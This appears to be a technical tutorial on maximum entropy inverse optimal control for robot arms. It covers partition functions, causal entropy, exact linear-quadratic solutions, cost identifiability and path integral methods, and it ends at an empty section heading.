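# Maximum entropy inverse optimal control in continuous state and action spaces

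## Learning a cost from demonstrated motion, and the integral that makes it hard

Inverse optimal control means inferring, from a recorded motion, the cost that the motion appears to minimise. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer writes down a cost and a computer searches for the motion that minimises it. The inverse problem arises in robotics and in the study of human movement because people perform many tasks well without being able to say what they are trading off. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples. Machine learning researchers usually call the problem inverse reinforcement learning and speak of a reward that the person maximises, which is the cost with its sign reversed.

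Take a person who holds a robot arm by the wrist and guides it across a table, around a full cup, to a plate. The arm logs its joint angles and velocities, which together make up its state, and software works out the joint torques that would produce the same motion, which are the actions. The record of one such motion is a demonstration. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to end. A feature is a number that one can measure on a trajectory, such as its total squared torque or the time the wrist spends within five centimetres of the cup. The cost is a weighted sum of features:

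C(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + … = θ·f(τ)

Here τ is the trajectory and θ the weights. The researcher chooses the features, and the learning algorithm has to find the weights. If closeness to the cup has a large weight and torque a small one, the person would rather take a long detour than risk a spill. A robot that has the weights can plan a motion for a cup in a different place, where replaying the recorded torques might knock it over. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* with the example of a route across a city. Copying an expert's turns fails at the first unfamiliar intersection, but a learned preference for fast roads with few stop signs still applies there.

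### Many costs for one motion

A demonstration does not determine the weights uniquely. If every weight is zero, every trajectory has zero cost and the demonstrated one is as good as any other. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses this degenerate case to show that the problem is ill-posed. Multiplying all the weights by ten does not change which trajectory has the lowest cost. Neither does adding a fixed cost for every centimetre the wrist rises and subtracting the same amount for every centimetre it falls, because the net change is the same for all trajectories between the same two heights. Gleave and Toyer point out that differences of this sort never change the best behaviour, so one may ignore them. Other differences do change it, though perhaps only in situations that no demonstration reached. For example, if a person never had a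 laptop on the table, their demonstrations don't show how far to keep from laptops.

Real people can also cause the opposite problem, because if the hand wavers or takes a wider detour than it needed to, there may be no weights except zeros that give that exact motion the lowest cost. Ziebart and colleagues therefore started from a weaker requirement, proposed by Abbeel and Ng in 2004, that the model's trajectories have the same features, on average, as the demonstrations. Because the cost is linear in the features, the trajectories then also have the same average cost as the demonstrations, whatever the person's true weights are.

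Averages still leave a great deal open. If the demonstrations use 10 units of squared torque on average, one model might produce 10 every time and another might alternate between 5 and 15. Ziebart and colleagues chose, from all the distributions that match the demonstrated features, the one with the greatest entropy. Entropy, −∫ p log p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and any less even choice would favour some trajectories for reasons that the features do not supply. The choice fixes the form of the model. To maximise the entropy subject to ∫ p(τ) f(τ) dτ = f̃ (the demonstrated average) and ∫ p(τ) dτ = 1, attach a multiplier θ to the first constraint and μ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero:

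−log p(τ) − 1 − θ·f(τ) − μ = 0

Solving for p(τ) gives the maximum entropy model:

p(τ) = exp(−C(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = ∫ exp(−C(τ)) dτ

The multipliers that enforce the matching are the cost weights. The partition function Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Under this model two trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by e, about 2.7. The overall size of the weights now describes how consistently a person chooses low-cost motions. Large weights describe a person who nearly always picks something close to the lowest-cost motion, small weights describe someone erratic, and zero weights make the definite and usually poor prediction that every motion is equally likely. The charge with a refund still has no effect on the probabilities, because it adds the same constant to every trajectory's cost and cancels against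 Z. The model defines a distribution over trajectories, and fitting it yields a single set of weights. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues introduces the method as finding a distribution over reward functions, but its equations, like those of 2008, define one over trajectories. Bayesian methods do infer a distribution over cost functions, but Gleave and Toyer describe them as hard to scale beyond small discrete problems.

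### What each learning step needs

Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The log likelihood of the demonstrations, per demonstration, is

L(θ) = −θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

Differentiating log Z brings down a factor of −f(τ) inside the integral, and dividing by Z turns the result into an average under the model. Hence

∇L(θ) = E[f(τ)] − f̃

which is the expected features minus the demonstrated ones. (Papers that use rewards have the two terms the other way round.) If the model's trajectories use more torque than the person did, the gradient for the torque weight is positive, the weight goes up, and torque-hungry motions become less likely at the next step. Learning stops when the averages agree. The second derivative of L is minus the covariance matrix of the features, which can never be positive in any direction, so there are no false peaks on which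 the search could get stuck.

A one-dimensional example shows the whole cycle. Let y be the wrist's sideways displacement, in centimetres, from a reference path as it passes the cup, and let the cost be θy². Then Z is √(π/θ), and the mean of y² under the model is 1/(2θ). Suppose the mean of y² in the demonstrations is 4. At a starting weight of θ = 0.05, the model's mean is 10 and the gradient is 10 − 4 = 6, so θ rises until it reaches 0.125, where the model's mean is also 4.

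This case is easy because the integral has a known solution. For the arm, f̃ can be computed directly from the recordings, but E[f(τ)] is an average over every trajectory the arm could have followed, and it changes whenever the weights change. Each step of the search therefore needs either Z as a function of the weights or another way to get expectations under the model.

Using the exact integral Z also assumes that the person compared all routes, if noisily. The arm can pass the cup on the left or on the right, and Z adds up the paths on both sides. If the best path on the left has a cost 3 units lower than the best on the right, and the paths around each are equally spread out, the model gives the right-hand side a probability of about 5%. Someone who always goes right, perhaps only because of where they happen to stand, then looks very improbable, and the fit will distort the weights until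 going right appears to have a low cost. Yet the path on the right can be locally optimal, meaning that every slightly altered trajectory has a higher cost, without being globally optimal, meaning that no trajectory at all has a lower cost. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) gives the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is not the best one. Its method avoids comparing all routes by using a Gaussian around each demonstration in place of the full integral.

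### Chance in the dynamics

All this assumes deterministic dynamics, where the start state and the actions determine the whole trajectory, so a probability for each trajectory fully describes the person's behaviour. With random dynamics, the person chooses the action but chance determines the outcome. The 2008 paper handled this by multiplying exp(−C) by the transition probabilities, as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour, and Gammelli and colleagues still give that formula for stochastic environments. Gleave and Toyer show how it fails with an agent that can take a sure path to a goal with reward 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a reward of −100. Without discounting, the formula gives the sure path a weight of e, the successful shortcut e/2 and the failed one almost nothing. It therefore predicts successful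 shortcuts a third of the time and failures almost never, which no policy could produce because the shortcut fails half the time. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, instead compute a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, working backwards from the last step. In terms of costs, Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + E[V(s′)], V(s) = −log ∫ exp(−Q(s,a)) da, and the probability density of action a in state s is exp(V(s) − Q(s,a)). The expectation averages over outcomes that the person cannot yet know. When the outcome is certain, the expectation drops out, and multiplying these densities along a trajectory gives exp(−C)/Z again. Random dynamics also affect the fitting. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that maximum likelihood and entropy-regularised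 feature matching coincide on any finite set of demonstrations when the dynamics are deterministic, whereas random transitions leave a residual difference that can give the likelihood several local optima.

### Why a grid does not rescue the calculation

The 2008 model worked at scale on a discrete problem. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over more than 100,000 miles and represented the road network as about 300,000 road segments, each a state, with 900,000 possible transitions. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most likely route under the fitted model shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route and 77.7% for the next-best model. Ziebart and colleagues report that the small margin over the next-best model is statistically significant.

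They did not list the routes. With three choices at each junction, a trip of 50 segments has about 7 × 10²³ of them. Their algorithm instead works backwards from the end, and in cost form the recursion is

Z(s) = Σ exp(−c(s,a)) Z(s′), summed over the actions a available in s

where s′ is the segment to which action a leads. Each pass visits every transition once per time step, 45 million terms for the same trip. A forward pass then uses the resulting action probabilities to count how often the model visits each segment, and those counts give the expected features. (For speed, the taxi experiment also restricted the routes to a smaller class of reasonably good ones.)

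This recursion can be run on an arm by dividing each angle and velocity into bins, but the number of bins is a problem. An arm that moves in a plane has an angle and a velocity for each link, so n links give 2n state dimensions. The table uses 20 bins per dimension and 20 torque levels per joint.

| Links | State dimensions | States | State-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 160,000 | 64 million |
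| 4 | 8 | 25.6 billion | about 4 × 10¹⁵ |

A two-link arm is a smaller problem than the Pittsburgh road network only in number of states. Storing one number per state for a four-link arm takes about 200 gigabytes, and the algorithm must repeat the backward pass for every time step and after every change of the weights. A seven-joint arm, a common design for manipulation, has 14 state dimensions and would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ states.

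A grid with 20 bins is also coarse, because each bin covers 18 degrees of a full turn. At the end of a half-metre link, that is an arc of nearly 16 centimetres, which is wider than the cup, so the grid cannot reliably distinguish a near miss from a collision. Halving the width of the bins multiplies the number of states by 16 for two links and by 256 for four. Levine and Koltun encountered both problems when they used a grid version of the maximum entropy method as a baseline on simulated planar arms. The method ran with two links but had discretisation error, even with features that could express the true reward, and it was intractable beyond two links.

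When the dynamics are deterministic, the actions determine the states, so Z can also be written as an integral over action sequences alone, as Levine and Koltun do. This removes the need for a state grid, but a motion of 100 time steps with seven torques at each step then requires an integral over 700 variables.

### What changes when actions are continuous

In a discrete problem with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, Z is a finite sum and always exists. The 2008 paper found a convergence problem only over infinite horizons, where a sum over ever longer paths can fail to converge even if every state has a negative reward. With continuous actions, Z can be infinite even for a single step. If the only feature is closeness to the cup, and nothing limits or penalises torque, then infinitely many violent motions far from the cup have about the same cost, so the integral of exp(−C)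 over them is infinite and the model does not exist. Even a cost that grows without limit may grow too slowly for the integral to be finite. For example, if C(u) = a log(1 + |u|) for an action u, then exp(−C) is (1 + |u|) to the power −a, which has a finite integral only if a is greater than 1.

This can disrupt a search even if it starts at a weight where Z is finite. In the one-number example, suppose the weight is 0.125 and new demonstrations have a mean square of 100. The gradient is now 4 − 100 = −96, and any step size above about 0.0013 makes the weight negative, where Z is infinite. Such a step overshoots the solution, θ = 0.005, where Z is finite.

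Theorists usually make assumptions that keep Z finite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume bounded rewards and define entropy relative to a finite reference measure, which assigns a size to every set of actions and a finite size M to the whole action space. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses the same approach in its extension to continuous actions. If every step costs between −B and B and the motion has T steps, Z must lie between (M exp(−B))ᵀ and (M exp(B))ᵀ. Motors with torque limits fit these assumptions. A quadratic penalty on unlimited torques violates them because it is unbounded, but one can move the penalty into the reference measure, which then becomes a Gaussian of finite total size.

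The reference measure also affects which behaviour a continuous model predicts, an issue that seldom arises in discrete models. A density is a probability per unit of some quantity, so its value depends on the quantity and unit chosen. Suppose the action is the angle to which a one-metre link turns, anywhere from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right, and every angle has the same cost. If the density is defined per unit of angle, the maximum entropy model makes all angles equally likely. The sideways position of the tip is the sine of the angle, so the tip lies more than about 87 centimetres from the centre line whenever the link turns more than 60 degrees to either side, which happens a third of the time. If the modeller instead made all sideways positions equally likely, which is also a uniform model, the tip would be that far out only 13% of the time.

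The general rule follows from changing variables in the integral. If positions x are a smooth, invertible function of actions u, a model with density exp(−C)/Z over actions has this density over positions:

exp(−(C + log |dx/du|)) / Z

For many variables, |dx/du| is the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix of derivatives. The choice of coordinates acts like an extra, unintended cost term. The lowest-cost trajectory is the same in both coordinate systems, but the most probable one may differ. Two researchers who fit the same features to the same demonstrations can get different weights if one integrates over torques and the other over positions. I doubt there is a neutral choice, since the reference measure is in effect an assumption about what a person with no preferences would do.

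If the dynamics are linear, the extra term is a constant and cancels against Z. If the cost is also quadratic and rises in every direction in which the actions can change, exp(−C) is a Gaussian with a finite integral. The 2010 backward recursion of Ziebart and colleagues then has an exact solution that needs no grid.

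## An exact solution for linear dynamics and quadratic costs (2010)

A linear-quadratic problem has the dynamics x′ = Ax + Bu + ε. Here x is the vector of states, measured as deviations from a target, and u is the vector of actions. The matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, B describes how the actions push it, and ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero. Each step costs

c(x,u) = xᵀWx + uᵀRu

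where the symmetric matrices W and R hold the weights that the researcher wants to find. Few machines are linear over their whole range, but many are nearly linear close to one operating point, such as a helicopter in a hover.

### The backward recursion

Suppose that the value function at the next time step is quadratic, V(x′) = x′ᵀPx′ + constant. This is true at the end of the motion, where V is just the cost of the final state and P equals W. Putting the dynamics into Q(x,u) = c(x,u) + E[V(x′)] gives

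Q(x,u) = xᵀ(W + AᵀPA)x + 2uᵀBᵀPAx + uᵀ(R + BᵀPB)u + constant

The noise ε changes only the constant. Now write H for the action block R + BᵀPB, and K for H⁻¹BᵀPA. Completing the square in u turns the same expression into

Q(x,u) = (u + Kx)ᵀH(u + Kx) + xᵀP₋x + constant, with P₋ = W + AᵀPA − KᵀHK

The soft minimum V(x) = −log ∫ exp(−Q(x,u)) du is now easy to compute. The term in P₋ does not involve u, so it comes out of the integral, and what remains is a Gaussian integral whose value for m actions is √(πᵐ/det H). That number is the same at every state. V is therefore quadratic again, with P₋ in place of P, and the calculation repeats one step earlier. The policy has the density

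p(u|x) = √(det H/πᵐ) exp(−(u + Kx)ᵀH(u + Kx))

This is a Gaussian with mean −Kx and covariance ½H⁻¹. It exists if H is positive definite, which is true when R is positive definite and W is positive semidefinite.

The update from P to P₋ is the Riccati equation of ordinary optimal control, so the mean action is exactly the one a noise-free optimal controller would take. In general, a soft minimum favours states from which many actions are nearly as good as the best one, which shifts the predicted behaviour away from the optimum. Here the range of nearly-best actions is equally wide at every state, so this shift does not occur.

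The recursion that Ziebart and colleagues print in the 2010 paper leaves R out of the action block, although their formula for Q a few lines earlier includes it, so it is safer to derive the solution again before implementing it. Doerr, Linares and Furfaro (2019) include R in the block in *Space Objects Maneuvering Prediction via Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also put a factor of ½ in front of the quadratic cost, which makes the covariance H⁻¹ instead of ½H⁻¹.

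### One dimension, worked through

Let x be the distance in centimetres between the wrist and its intended path, and let each action shift the wrist by u, so that x′ = x + u. With a cost of x² + u² per step, H = 1 + P, the gain is K = P/(1 + P), and P₋ = 1 + K.

| Actions left | P at the next state | Gain K | Action variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.615 | 0.192 |
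| many | 1.618 | 0.618 | 0.191 |

With one action left, the person corrects half of the error on average. They correct more, and choose more precisely, when more actions are left, because any error that remains is penalized at every later step too. The recursion as printed in 2010 would keep P at 1 and the gain at 0.5 regardless of the number of actions left, as if the person never planned more than one step ahead.

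The model fixes how much a person's errors add to the cost on average. The extra cost of an action u over the best one is (u + Kx)ᵀH(u + Kx), and its average under a covariance of ½H⁻¹ is m/2, where m is the number of action components. The person therefore incurs half a unit of extra cost per component per step, whatever W and R are. For a seven-joint arm over 100 time steps, the total is 350 units. With larger weights, the same extra cost corresponds to a smaller deviation. The model also assumes that a person's actions vary most in the directions where errors add least to the cost. The actions of a person whose hand shakes equally in all directions may not match this pattern, and fitting the model may then change the weights to account for the tremor.

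Arenz (2014), in *Feature Extraction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared V with the expected cost of following the same noisy policy. Expressed as a cost, V is the expected cost minus the entropy of the remaining actions. That entropy doesn't depend on the state, so both functions lead to the same policy.

Because the exact answer is known, the problem is also a useful test for algorithms meant for harder cases. In *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network policy that can represent distributions of almost any shape and tested it on a system with five state variables and five action variables. They drew 12,800 actions at each state along 50 test trajectories, and the sample mean and covariance were close to the exact values. The simulator supplied the rewards, so this forward problem tested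 the kind of policy computation that inverse methods rely on, but not the inference of a cost.

### From behaviour back to weights

In one dimension the calculation can run in reverse. Let the cost be wx² + ru², and suppose that a long record of behaviour shows a steady gain K and an action variance s². The variance is 1/(2H), so H is 1/(2s²). The gain is P/H, so P is KH, and r is whatever remains of H. In the steady state P₋ equals P, which leaves w = K²H. Hence

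w = K²/(2s²) and r = (1 − K)/(2s²)

With K = 0.618 and s² = 0.191, both weights are 1. In this steady case, fitting the model amounts to an ordinary regression of actions on states. The slope gives the ratio of the weights, w/r = K²/(1 − K), and the scatter around the line gives their overall size. If K were the same but s² were a tenth as large, both weights would be 10.

Noise-free optimal control does not determine the overall scale of the cost weights. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, study a controller that replans at every step and carries out only the first action of each plan. They remove the ambiguity by requiring the diagonal entries of R to add up to 1. The maximum entropy model fixes the scale only relative to an assumed noise level. Zhang, Hu and colleagues,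 for example, multiply the entropy by an adjustable factor α, which makes the covariance proportional to α. Doubling both α and every weight gives the same behaviour, so the demonstrations determine the weights only once α is set, and here it is 1.

Whether the fitted weights reflect the person's preferences depends on where the scatter comes from. If jitter in the recorded actions raises the measured variance from 0.191 to 0.382, both fitted weights halve, although the person's preferences are unchanged. Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, assume instead that the demonstrator behaves optimally and that zero-mean noise corrupts the observations. They prove that their estimate converges to the true cost as data accumulate. Under that assumption the amount of noise carries no information about the cost, whereas in the maximum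 entropy model it sets the cost's scale. A recording of one person's movements contains both variation in the person's actions and measurement noise, and the formulas above cannot separate them.

If a person overshoots with a gain of 1.1, correcting more than the whole error, the formula for r gives a negative action weight, which treats effort as rewarding. With many dimensions, gradient steps can produce such weights by accident. Arenz warns that if the state-weight matrix stops being positive semidefinite, it violates the assumptions of the solution and can make the algorithm fail. He avoids this by writing the matrix as LLᵀ, which is always positive semidefinite, and learning the entries of the lower triangular matrix L.

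### Which moments the fit matches

In more than one dimension the weights usually have no such formula, and the search adjusts them until the feature expectations agree. The features are now products of pairs of states and products of pairs of actions, summed over the motion. The expected total cost is

tr(W E[Σ xxᵀ]) + tr(R E[Σ uuᵀ])

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and Σ sums over time steps. Matching the two matrices of second moments therefore guarantees the same expected cost for every possible W and R. In the one-dimensional example, the long-run averages are 0.224 for x² and 0.276 for u² when the noise in the actions is the only noise. If the true cost were 3x² + 0.2u², the demonstrator and a model with the same averages would both pay about 0.73 per step.

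The guarantee covers only costs built from the matched products. If the cost has linear terms, or products of a state and an action, the corresponding averages must be matched as well. Doerr and colleagues cover all of these by stacking 1, x and u into one vector and matching the average of that vector times its own transpose. The sums can also match even when the behaviour at each moment does not, since a model could vary too much early in a motion and too little later.

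The forward pass that gives the expectations now has to track only a mean and a covariance. Each time step multiplies the mean state by A − BK. The state covariance becomes

(A − BK)S(A − BK)ᵀ + ½BH⁻¹Bᵀ + Σε

where S is the covariance before the step and Σε that of the dynamics noise. For a seven-joint arm with linearised dynamics, the largest of these matrices is 14 by 14.

Once the weights are known, a robot doesn't need to copy the demonstrator's noise. Ziebart and colleagues state that the optimal controller for the learned cost is always at least as good as the demonstrations under the original, unknown cost. This is because, under linear dynamics, random deviations in the actions add a positive semidefinite term to the second moments of both states and actions. Removing the deviations removes that term, which cannot raise any quadratic cost with positive semidefinite weights. The argument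 holds for expectations and assumes that the moments match exactly, which a handful of demonstrations can only approximate.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter with linearised, random dynamics. They took an optimal controller designed for hovering, sampled its actions noisily, and recorded five demonstrations of 100 time steps each. They also fitted maximum margin planning, an earlier method that looks for weights under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a margin. They then computed the optimal controller for each learned cost and scored its trajectories with the true cost. The maximum entropy controller did better than the demonstrations, and the maximum margin controller performed poorly. They say the maximum margin controller did poorly because no cost function has an optimal trajectory with the features of the noisy demonstrations.

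This is good evidence that the method tolerates imperfect demonstrations, though in favourable conditions. The dynamics were linear and known, the true cost was quadratic, and the demonstrator was an optimal controller with noise added. All three conditions might fail with a human pilot. Doerr and colleagues applied the method to satellites that hold their position in low and geostationary orbits. They linearised the orbital motion around a reference orbit, and they too generated the demonstrations with a linear-quadratic controller.

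### Costs that the demonstrations cannot separate

Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an optimal policy reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answer the question for policies with an entropy term, and their answer is that even perfect knowledge of the policy leaves a whole family of costs. In cost form and without discounting, one may pick any function v of the state and replace c by

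c(x,u) + v(x) − E[v(x′)]

without changing the policy. This is the charge with a refund from the previous section, in a form that works for random dynamics. Their proof is for finitely many states and actions, where the size of the family follows from a count. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free.

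For a quadratic cost, take v(x) = xᵀSx with any symmetric matrix S. The weights change as follows:

- W becomes W + S − AᵀSA.
- R becomes R − BᵀSB.
- A product of states and actions appears, −2xᵀAᵀSBu.

In a motion of fixed length, the cost of the final state also needs an extra xᵀSx term. In the one-dimensional example, S = 0.5 turns x² + u² into x² − xu + 0.5u². The new cost is positive except when both state and action are zero, and it halves the weight on effort, u². The steady gain is still 0.618 and the variance still 0.191, so no amount of data from this system would be enough to distinguish the two costs.

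The two costs would give different gains if the system changed. If the motor lost half its strength, so that x′ = x + 0.5u, solving the recursion again would give a steady gain of 0.78 for the first cost and 0.87 for the second. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that demonstrations under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determine that reward up to a constant. A researcher who plans to use a learned cost on a different robot would benefit from recording demonstrations under more than one set of dynamics.

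Ruling out products of states and actions in advance removes some of the freedom, because S must then satisfy AᵀSB = 0. In the one-dimensional example only S = 0 does, which is why the formulas for w and r gave a unique answer. In most mechanical systems some freedom remains. Consider a mass with position p and velocity v, where the action changes only the velocity and a time step lasts d seconds. Adding σ times the squared position before each step and subtracting σ times the squared position after it changes the cost of the step by −2σd·pv − σd²v². This change doesn't involve the action, so a fit can shift weight between the squared velocity and the product of position and velocity without affecting its predictions. Assuming that W is diagonal, with no weight on such products, would remove the remaining freedom here, but only through the researcher's choice.

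Noise-free demonstrations determine less of the cost. Jin and colleagues show that, for a purely quadratic cost with n states and m actions, at most mn unknown weights can be recovered, because the gain matrix has only mn entries. For a seven-joint arm, the gain matrix has 98 entries, while W and R together have 133 independent weights, or 132 once the scale is fixed. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators (2023)* likewise finds that recovering the state weights from optimal trajectories is generally ill-posed. Recovery is sometimes possible over a finite horizon, and Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018) give sufficient conditions for a unique cost. One reason is that the gain changes as the end of the horizon approaches, as it does in the table, so complete trajectories carry more information than a single steady gain.

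Another response is to accept the family of rewards and choose one by a fixed rule. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning (2025)* selects a reward by least squares and proves bounds on the error in reconstructing it from finite data. This makes the answer reproducible, but it gives no reason to believe that the selected reward is the person's actual reward.

### Matching the distribution at every time step

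A fixed quadratic cost pulls the system towards one target throughout the motion. Many movements have several targets in sequence, or need precision only at certain moments, such as when a peg enters a hole. The backward recursion allows W, R and the target to differ at each time step, but the number of weights then grows with the length of the motion. It also grows with the square of the number of variables, because each product of two variables has its own weight.

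Arenz, Abdulsamad and Neumann (2016), in *Optimal Control and Inverse Optimal Control by Distribution Matching*, found that ordinary gradient steps cope badly with so many weights. Their method starts from a Gaussian distribution qₜ over positions at each time step, estimated from the demonstrations. It looks for a policy that keeps as much entropy as possible while its own distribution pₜ stays close to qₜ, with closeness measured by the relative entropy (the expected log ratio of the two densities). At the solution, the cost of being at position y at time t is

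βₜ(log pₜ(y) − log qₜ(y)) + constant

where βₜ sets how closely the distributions must match. The formula makes positions expensive when the policy visits them more often than the demonstrator did. If both distributions are Gaussian, their logarithms are quadratic, so the cost is quadratic too and the exact recursion applies. The demonstrations need not include actions, which is an advantage when the only record is a video of a person.

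The formula is circular, because pₜ depends on the policy and the policy depends on the cost. Arenz and colleagues therefore compute pₜ for the current weights, use the formula to get new weights, and move only part of the way towards them. For the quadratic weights, the resulting step compares inverse covariances, whereas the ordinary gradient compares second moments. This matters because the linear and quadratic weights jointly determine the target. If the means already match but the variances don't, the gradient changes only the quadratic weight, which moves the target away from where it should be. On a toy problem with one variable and two time steps, the new rule recovered the true reward in three iterations. The gradient method quickly found a good target but was still far from the right precision after a thousand iterations.

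The larger comparison used simulated linear systems with 8 to 32 actions and up to 1,000 time steps. The true reward favoured four points along the way and penalised effort. The gradient version, run with a standard optimiser, often failed to match the demonstrated distribution even after several hours, and Arenz and colleagues describe their rule as several orders of magnitude more efficient. Both methods can use the same exact recursion, so the experiment shows that computing Z exactly does not make the search for the weights fast.

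A handwriting test shows why the fit should account for the dynamics. An earlier method learned a time-varying cost for pen movements without accounting for them. When Arenz and colleagues computed the optimal controller for a cost learned this way, it was too stiff and kept the pen closer to the average letter than the demonstrations were. Their own fit, which included the dynamics, reproduced the spread of the demonstrations. The earlier controller was probably too stiff because momentum already keeps a pen from wandering, and a cost learned without accounting for this adds the same restraint again.

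For nonlinear systems, Arenz and colleagues repeatedly linearise the dynamics around the current motion and limit how much the policy changes each round so that the linear approximation stays usable. On a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright, their method ended closer to the target distribution than a competing imitation method, but the competitor gave good results after far fewer trials. The hardest test was a frictionless chain of four links, which is too large to discretise on a grid. They gave the algorithm only the joint positions from demonstrated swing-ups, and the learned cost reproduced the movement.

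A cost with a separate target at every time step is close to a description of the recorded motion. It also specifies which moments require precision, and it can be optimised again for an arm with different masses. But the targets don't change if someone moves the cup.

### When the true cost is not quadratic

Jin and colleagues prove that all quadratic costs that reproduce the observed noise-free actions also give the same action at every state in the affine hull of the observed states (the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through them). Outside the hull, their results only bound the error. The hull extends without limit, so observations at two different states determine the predicted action everywhere on the line through them. That prediction is correct if the person's controller is truly linear-quadratic, but otherwise the data support it only near the states the person visited.

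It fails for the cup on the table. Let y be the sideways distance in centimetres between the wrist and the centre of the cup, and suppose the true cost of passing at y is 0.05y² + 10 exp(−y²/50). The first term penalises detours and the second penalises closeness to the cup. The two best routes have equal cost and pass 8.3 centimetres from the centre, one on each side.

If all the demonstrations pass on the right, a quadratic cost that matches their mean and variance has its minimum near 8.2 centimetres on that side. It assigns the equally good route on the left a cost about 29 units higher, which makes that route practically impossible. The result is worse if the demonstrations are split evenly between the sides. The mean of y is then zero, the mean of y² is about 71, and the matching quadratic is 0.007y², with its minimum at the centre of the cup. Under this model, 28% of paths pass within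 three centimetres of the centre, compared with about 2% under the true cost. The model matches the second moments exactly, but this no longer guarantees equal performance, because the true penalty for closeness isn't quadratic.

The recursion is still useful when a movement has one clear target, and researchers have since used it to predict where a hand or a cursor is going. For tasks with obstacles, the features have to describe the obstacle itself, so that their weights have the same meaning on both sides of the cup. A quadratic can then serve as a temporary approximation around each demonstration, as in Levine and Koltun's method, without requiring the learned cost itself to be quadratic.

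## Path integrals and sampled motions for robot arms (2010 to 2013)

The linear-quadratic solution fails for the cup because the penalty for closeness is not quadratic. Arms add a second problem because their dynamics are nearly linear only over small movements. Path integral control, a branch of optimal control, allows nonlinear dynamics and any cost on the states, but it restricts how the actions and the noise enter. From 2010 onwards, several groups used its formula for the probability of a trajectory to learn cost functions for robot arms. They replaced the integral over all trajectories with a sum over sampled ones, often fewer than a hundred.

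### When optimal control produces exp(−cost)

Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, consider systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)(u + ε)

The drift f(x) is the way the state changes when nobody acts, and it may be any nonlinear function. The actions u enter linearly through G(x), and Gaussian noise ε enters through the same G(x). The cost of a motion is

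φ(x_T) + ∫ (q(x) + ½uᵀRu) dt

The final cost φ and the state cost q can take any form and can include a penalty for closeness to the cup, but the action cost must be quadratic. The noise covariance must also be related to the action cost by Σε = λR⁻¹, for some number λ.

To see what the last condition achieves, compare the controlled system with the same system left alone. The relative entropy between their two distributions over paths is the expected value of ½∫uᵀΣε⁻¹u dt. Under the condition, this equals the expected action cost divided by λ. The total expected cost is therefore

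E[φ + ∫q dt] + λ × (relative entropy from the uncontrolled paths)

The distribution with the lowest total is the uncontrolled one multiplied by exp(−(φ + ∫q dt)/λ) and rescaled. The uncontrolled paths are the drift plus Gaussian noise, so their density also has an exponential form. Multiplying the two gives

p(τ) ∝ exp(−S(τ)/λ), with S(τ) = φ + ∫ [q + ½(dx/dt − f)ᵀ(GR⁻¹Gᵀ)⁻¹(dx/dt − f)] dt

where the last term covers only the parts of the state that the actions push directly. For a mass on a frictionless table, that term is the squared force needed to produce the recorded acceleration, times a constant. One can compute S from recorded states alone if f and G are known. If G varies with the state, as it does for an arm whose inertia depends on its posture, the density of the uncontrolled paths has a further factor that acts like an extra cost, much as a change of coordinates does. The formula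 that Aghasadeghi and Bretl use leaves this factor out.

The result has the form of the maximum entropy model with cost S/λ, but here the person responds perfectly to every disturbance, and their motions vary only because of noise in the muscles or motors. In the previous sections, motions varied because the person chose imperfectly.

The noise condition is restrictive because it fixes the relative costs of effort at different joints before any fitting begins, and in the inverse problem those costs are part of what the researcher wants to find. If the noise at the shoulder has four times the variance of the noise at the wrist, the cost weight on squared torque at the shoulder must be a quarter of the weight at the wrist. Aghasadeghi and Bretl's algorithm therefore treats the ratios within R as known and can learn only the overall scale. They defend the condition by saying that noisier actions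 need more control authority, which may be a sensible rule when the goal is to design a controller rather than infer costs.

The condition does not hold for a motor with both low noise and a low control cost. It also does not hold for human muscles, whose noise grows with the force they produce, or for disturbances that bypass the motors, such as a knock to the forearm. In a noise-free simulation, λ would have to be zero and every path would be exactly optimal. Later algorithms mostly avoid the issue by absorbing λ into the weights and using exp(−cost) as a maximum entropy model, whatever causes the paths to vary.

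### A finite set of trajectories in place of Z

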